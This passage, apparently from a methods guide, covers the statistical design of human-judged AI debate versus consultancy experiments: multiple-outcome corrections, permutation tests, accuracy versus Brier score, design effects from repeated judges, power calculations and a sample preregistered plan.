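Testing the measures in a fixed order avoids the need for stricter thresholds. The researcher might register accuracy first and the Brier score second, with a 5% threshold for each, and test the second only if the first is significant. If debate has no effect on either, a false positive can occur only when the accuracy test produces one, which happens 5% of the time.

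The loss of power depends on which measure the researcher tests first. With 170 trials per group in the same example, the test of accuracy has a power of about 62%, and the test of the Brier score, if used alone, has a power of 80%. If accuracy comes first, the researcher can claim a significant result on the Brier score in no more than about 62% of experiments, because the result on accuracy must be significant too. Putting the Brier score first restores its 80% power, but then the researcher can claim a significant effect on accuracy only if the effect on the Brier score is also significant.

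A permutation test can take advantage of the correlation between measures. The researcher calculates a test statistic for each measure, such as the difference between conditions divided by its standard error, and records the largest absolute value. The researcher then shuffles the labels "debate" and "consultancy" thousands of times, recalculating all the statistics and recording the largest absolute value from each shuffle. If the largest value from the real data exceeds those from 95% of the shuffles, the result is significant.

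The shuffled data go through the same search for the best measure as the real data, so the comparison is fair. Closely related measures rarely give very different statistics, which keeps the threshold for the best statistic low. With a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy and the Brier score, a result on either one is significant if its p-value is at most about 0.033, compared with 0.025 for the first step of the Holm correction. In the example, the Brier score would need about 190 trials per group instead of 205.

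The shuffling must follow the design of the experiment. If researchers assigned each judge to one condition, they must shuffle judges rather than single trials, or they will treat repeated judgments by one person as independent evidence. Carro and colleagues used a related method for people who had deliberated together. They randomly reversed the sign of each discussion room's net change in correct answers, so that each room counted as one unit.

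A significant result for the largest statistic shows that debate changed the judgments in some way. The researcher can claim better accuracy only if the accuracy statistic itself exceeds the threshold.

### Reporting every measure

Publishing all the results lets readers apply their own corrections without reducing statistical power. It also lets them see which results the researcher could choose from, but the false positive rate stays above 5% if the researcher still chooses the main result after seeing the data. Individual judgments are more useful than a table of averages, because other researchers can use them to calculate measures the original team left out.

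Related results do not confirm a finding independently. Carro and colleagues tested whether debate helped judges more if they had started with low confidence, splitting them by initial confidence at the median, at 50 and at 70. Each time, the less confident group gained about four or five percentage points more, but no difference was significant (all p > 0.15). The three results agree partly because most judges fall on the same side of every dividing line, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one alone.

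## Which measure should be primary, and how many trials does it need?

Accuracy is the better primary outcome when people will act on the verdict alone, and a proper score is better when they will also rely on the judge's confidence. The earlier estimate of 255 trials per group to detect a difference between 74% and 84% accuracy applies when every trial has a different judge. If each judge completes ten trials, the number rises to about 370, or about 285 if every judge takes part in both conditions.

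### The case for accuracy

In the debate setup that Irving et al. proposed, the judge must pick a winner, and accuracy measures how often that choice is right. Michael et al. treat accuracy as a measure of how well debate helps a supervisor with limited time. Carro et al. and Liu et al. also chose the verdict as their primary outcome. Judges in the detective-story experiment earned an extra 50 cents for naming the real culprit, so the bonus rewarded a correct verdict but not a careful confidence rating.

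Accuracy is also easy to compare across studies. Readers can compare 84% versus 74% in one experiment with 88% versus 78% in another, as long as they remember that the questions and judges differed. They can't do this with the confidence measures, because one team reported log scores with a length penalty, two reported Brier scores and another reported average ratings.

The most serious objection to accuracy is that it treats all errors alike. Elasky and colleagues studied verdicts that could serve as rewards in training, where accepting a wrong solution teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. In the three pairs of models where debate helped with programming and logic problems, it reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected right ones about as often as before. Accuracy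 alone doesn't show which kind of error debate reduced.

### The case for a proper score

Michael and colleagues recommend that future experiments collect probabilities, so that a judge who has learned nothing from a confusing debate can report that. They also suggest training an AI judge to predict human judges' credences. An AI judge trained this way would probably copy any overconfidence in those credences, and measuring accuracy would not reveal it. Still, their main result is a difference in accuracy, and none of the human experiments discussed here used a proper score as its primary outcome.

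A stronger argument is that credences can support decisions. Suppose a supervisor accepts an answer only if the judge's credence in it is at least c. A threshold of 90% makes sense if accepting a false answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a true one. In general, a threshold of c makes sense if the loss is c for accepting a false answer and 1 − c for rejecting a true one.

If the judge gives the true answer a credence of p, the supervisor rejects it at every threshold above p. The average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is (1 − p)²/2. The false answer has a credence of 1 − p, so the supervisor accepts it at every threshold below 1 − p, and the average loss is again (1 − p)²/2, half the Brier score. The Brier score therefore weights all thresholds equally, whereas accuracy depends only on the 50% threshold.

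The threshold can change which method is better. In the earlier example, debate judges are right 80% of the time and always report 95% confidence, while consultancy judges are right 78% of the time and always report 78%. At a threshold of 50%, the supervisor accepts every answer from both groups, and debate has the lower average loss (0.10 against 0.11). At 90%, the supervisor still accepts all the debate judges' answers but none of the consultancy judges', and consultancy has the lower loss (0.08 against 0.18). A team that knows which threshold supervisors will use can make average loss at that threshold its primary outcome. If the threshold is unknown, the Brier score is a reasonable substitute.

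The main objection is that judges' confidence may be only weakly related to whether they are right. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only four percentage points more often than judges overall. If the same is true of other judges, much of the variation in a proper score will come from how readily judges give extreme probabilities.

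### Accuracy first, a proper score second

A third option is to register accuracy as the primary outcome and a proper score as a secondary one. *Confirmation bias* comes close to this. In its experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a language model, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. The researchers registered predictions about accuracy and about the log-odds of the correct answer, with calibration as a secondary analysis.

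The drawback of this approach is that the measures can disagree. People who had read both arguments reached a final accuracy of 73%, against 69% for the others, and the registered test found no significant benefit. But their Brier score was significantly worse, at 0.376 against 0.329 (p = 0.006). These scores are almost certainly on the 0-to-2 scale, because someone who is right 73% of the time and always claims certainty would score only 0.27 on the 0-to-1 scale. Converted to the 0-to-1 scale, they are 0.188 and 0.165.

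The disagreement may have arisen because people who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's own answer, which was right in three cases out of four. They were more accurate when the model was wrong, but were probably less confident in many answers that the model got right. This gives supervisors a reason to avoid the arguments only if they rely on people's confidence, not just their verdicts. Registering both measures is therefore useful if the plan states which claim each one can support.

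Average log-odds are a poor choice for the second measure because they are not a proper score. If a judge's true credence in an answer is q and they report r, the expected log-odds on the correct answer are (2q − 1) × ln(r / (1 − r)). For any q above 50%, this value keeps rising as r approaches 100%. A group that exaggerates its confidence can therefore look better informed than it is.

### From a useful difference to a first trial count

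Suppose a team wants to know whether debate is better than consultancy for questions about hidden stories, and supervisors will act on the verdicts alone. The team makes accuracy its primary outcome and the Brier score its secondary one.

The team then needs to decide the smallest difference that would matter in practice. If supervisors will check 1,000 answers, a ten-point gain in accuracy means 100 fewer mistakes, which the team considers enough to justify switching to debate. The team should not simply reuse the gap from an earlier study, because significant results from small studies tend to overestimate real differences.

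Earlier results suggest that judges are about 74% accurate with consultancy, and the team plans to detect a rise to 84%. With 80% power, that takes 255 independent trials per group, while detecting a rise to 79% would take about 1,125. With 255 trials per group, the team would detect a real five-point benefit only about 27% of the time.

The Brier score might need only 170 trials per group, but that estimate assumes well-calibrated judges and a correct answer key. A team that uses the Brier score as its primary outcome would still be safer planning for the larger number, unless it has pilot data from similar judges.

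### Ten trials from one judge are not ten judges

Some judges are better than others, so two trials by the same judge tend to have similar results. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this similarity. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between judges. If each judge completes m trials in one condition, the required number of trials grows by a factor called the design effect:

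design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

With 20 judges per condition, ten trials each and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. The 200 trials in each condition are therefore equivalent to 200/1.45, or about 138, independent trials, which lowers the chance of detecting the ten-point difference from about 70% to 54%.

| Judges per condition | Trials per judge | Total trials per condition | Equivalent independent trials |
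|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 138 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 103 |
| 37 | 10 | 370 | 255 |
| 20 | 34 | 680 | 257 |

Recruiting more judges is much more efficient than giving the same judges more trials. At this ICC, 20 judges can't provide more information than 400 independent trials, no matter how many trials each judge completes.

An ICC of about 0.05 is consistent with the results from Michael and colleagues. They checked their main finding with a mixed-effects model, which estimates the difference between conditions while allowing judges to vary in skill:

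log-odds of a correct verdict = 1.8 + effect of the condition + judge's general skill + judge's extra skill in that condition.

The condition effect is 0 for human debate and −0.7 for human consultancy, so a typical judge is right about 86% of the time in debate and 75% in consultancy. Judges' general skill has a variance of 0.2, and skill specific to consultancy adds 0.3, so in the model about two-thirds of judges have an accuracy between 79% and 90% in debate and between 60% and 86% in consultancy. Converted to right and wrong verdicts, these variances give ICCs of roughly 0.03 for debate and 0.09 for consultancy. These estimates are rough because the study had only 19 participants.

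The model gives a p-value of 0.0487 for the difference between human debate and human consultancy, compared with 0.04 in the simple test. The change is small, probably because many of the same people judged both conditions, so their general skill affected both results. The model doesn't account for differences between debaters, who also took part in many trials.

A new experiment can have every judge complete five debates and five consultancies. Comparing each judge's results in the two conditions then cancels out general skill, leaving only differences in how much debate helps each person. With the variances that Michael and his co-authors estimated, this design would need about 285 trials per condition, from 57 judges.

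### Repeated questions

Questions vary in difficulty, so reusing them causes the same problem. If k judges see each question in a condition, the design effect gains a second term, (k − 1) × the ICC for questions. Michael and colleagues checked for this effect by comparing the variance of verdicts on the same question with the variance across all questions. The variance within questions was not lower, so they found no clear sign that the choice of question determined the result. But this was a weak test, because each human condition had only about 1.5 trials per question.

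Liu and colleagues avoided repeated judges by having each person judge one debate, but the 369 judgments covered only four stories. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (p < 0.001). Speaking order was fixed within each story, so the gap may exist because two of the stories were easier than the other two. With about 92 people per story, even an ICC of 0.05 gives a design effect of 5.6, which makes the 369 judgments equivalent to about 66 independent ones. Differences between stories are less of a threat to the experiment's main result, because the researchers added manipulative rhetoric to each side in turn within every story.

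A mixed-effects model can include both judges and questions, but it may be too complicated for the data. *Confirmation bias* planned such models, with four questions per person. The models for accuracy failed to find a stable solution, and some of those for log-odds were "singular", which usually means the software estimated one of the variances as zero. The paper also reports simpler models that leave out differences between people and questions. A better fallback is to calculate one result per judge and analyse those results, because this still accounts for repeated trials.

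### A power calculation for the wrong kind of outcome

Before recruiting, Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed 200 people, 20 for each of the ten combinations of five experimental procedures and two kinds of prior belief. They based the calculation on an analysis of variance, a method for comparing the averages of several groups, and assumed a "medium" effect of f = 0.25.

For two groups of equal size, that value means a gap of half a standard deviation. Verdicts near 50% accuracy have a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, so a medium effect is a gap of 25 points. The human experiments described so far found gaps of about 10 points.

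In one cell of 20 people with a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.112,

or about 11 percentage points. Chance alone could easily produce an observed accuracy anywhere between 30% and 70%. The researchers recruited more people than the minimum, with 32 to 48 in each cell of the main comparison, but that still leaves standard errors of 7 to 9 points.

They also used different tests from the one in the power calculation. Their main test compared how many judges switched to the right answer with how many switched away from it. If a quarter of the 92 judges switch, this test has 80% power to detect a net gain of about 14 points, before any correction for multiple tests. The observed gain was 16 points, so the study was large enough for this test.

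The study was too small to compare debate directly with consultancy. The smallest difference that a test can detect with 80% power is about 2.8 standard errors. Elasky and colleagues report the smallest detectable difference for their two non-significant comparisons and conclude that any benefit of debate there was probably no larger than 3 to 5 points of macro-F1. In the study by Carro and her co-authors, the standard error of the difference in final accuracy is 7.6 points, so the smallest detectable gap is about 21 points. Detecting the nine-point gap they observed would take nearly 500 people per group.

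### What an opening credence adds

Judges' opening answers can make a comparison more precise and correct for groups that started out different. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate judges started ten points behind consultancy judges and finished nine points ahead. Researchers can adjust for the unequal start with

adjusted difference = difference in final accuracy − b × difference in opening accuracy.

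The value of b is how much more likely judges are to finish with the right answer if they started with it. Comparing only the final results sets b to 0, and comparing the changes sets it to 1. The individual switches imply a value of about 0.36:

| Comparison | b | Debate's advantage | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy only | 0 | 9 points | 0.25 |
| Adjusted for opening answer | 0.36 | 12 points | 0.09 |
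| Change in accuracy | 1 | 19 points | 0.03 |

The comparison of changes overstates debate's advantage because it assumes that an initial ten-point lead would have lasted until the end. Many judges changed their minds, so most of that lead would have disappeared anyway. The adjusted result favours debate but is not statistically significant.

The same counts show which judges benefited:

| Opening answer | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
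|---|---|---|
| Right | 34 of 38 (89%) | 23 of 41 (56%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

Debate's advantage over consultancy came entirely from judges who were right to begin with. Consultancy led 44% of them away from the right answer, while debate led only 11% away. Among judges who started out wrong, consultancy corrected slightly more than debate did. A rough test of whether debate's advantage differs between the two groups gives a p-value of about 0.004. But this pattern was noticed only after the results were in, so a new experiment would have to test it.

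Adjustment can't account for every difference between groups. Average pay was £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy, so the two conditions may have attracted different people or taken different amounts of effort. The researchers also deleted some responses at random to balance the number of judges with correct and incorrect beliefs about the general topic. Adjusting for those beliefs would have corrected for the imbalance without discarding data.

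How much it helps to adjust for opening credence depends on what judges already believe. If opening and final results have correlation r, adjustment reduces the required number of trials by a fraction of about r². The reduction is about 13% for the judges in this study, but almost zero for judges of hidden stories, who nearly all start close to 50%. Adjustment also barely changes the estimate when groups start out alike. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the opening Brier scores were 0.272 for debate and 0.266 for consultancy, and debate's final advantage is 0.104 without adjustment and 0.110 if b is 1.

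### The written plan

The team studying hidden stories can now write down its analysis before collecting data. It rounds the 57 judges up to 60:

| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Judges | 60 people, each judging five debates and five consultancies in random order |
| Questions | 300, each used once in debate and once in consultancy, with different judges |
| Primary outcome | Accuracy; judges who finish on exactly 50% must still choose an answer |
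| Main test | Subtract each judge's consultancy accuracy from their debate accuracy, then test whether the average of the 60 differences is zero, at the 5% level |
| Secondary outcome | Brier score, tested the same way, but only if the main test is significant |
| Opening credence | Recorded, but not used in the main test |
| Further check | Mixed-effects model with judges and questions; the main test stands if the model fails |
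| Exclusions | Judges who fail a check of the instructions before their first trial |
| End of data collection | When 60 judges have finished, whatever the results |

The team should recruit more than 60 people, because some will drop out or fail the check. Liu and colleagues excluded 8% of completed submissions, and Carro and colleagues kept about 73% of the people they recruited. To end up with 60 people, the team would need to recruit about 65 at Liu's rate of loss or about 82 at Carro's.

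The plan needs 600 trials, while Michael and colleagues collected 413 in about seven months. A team that can run only 300 can expect to miss a real ten-point difference about half the time.
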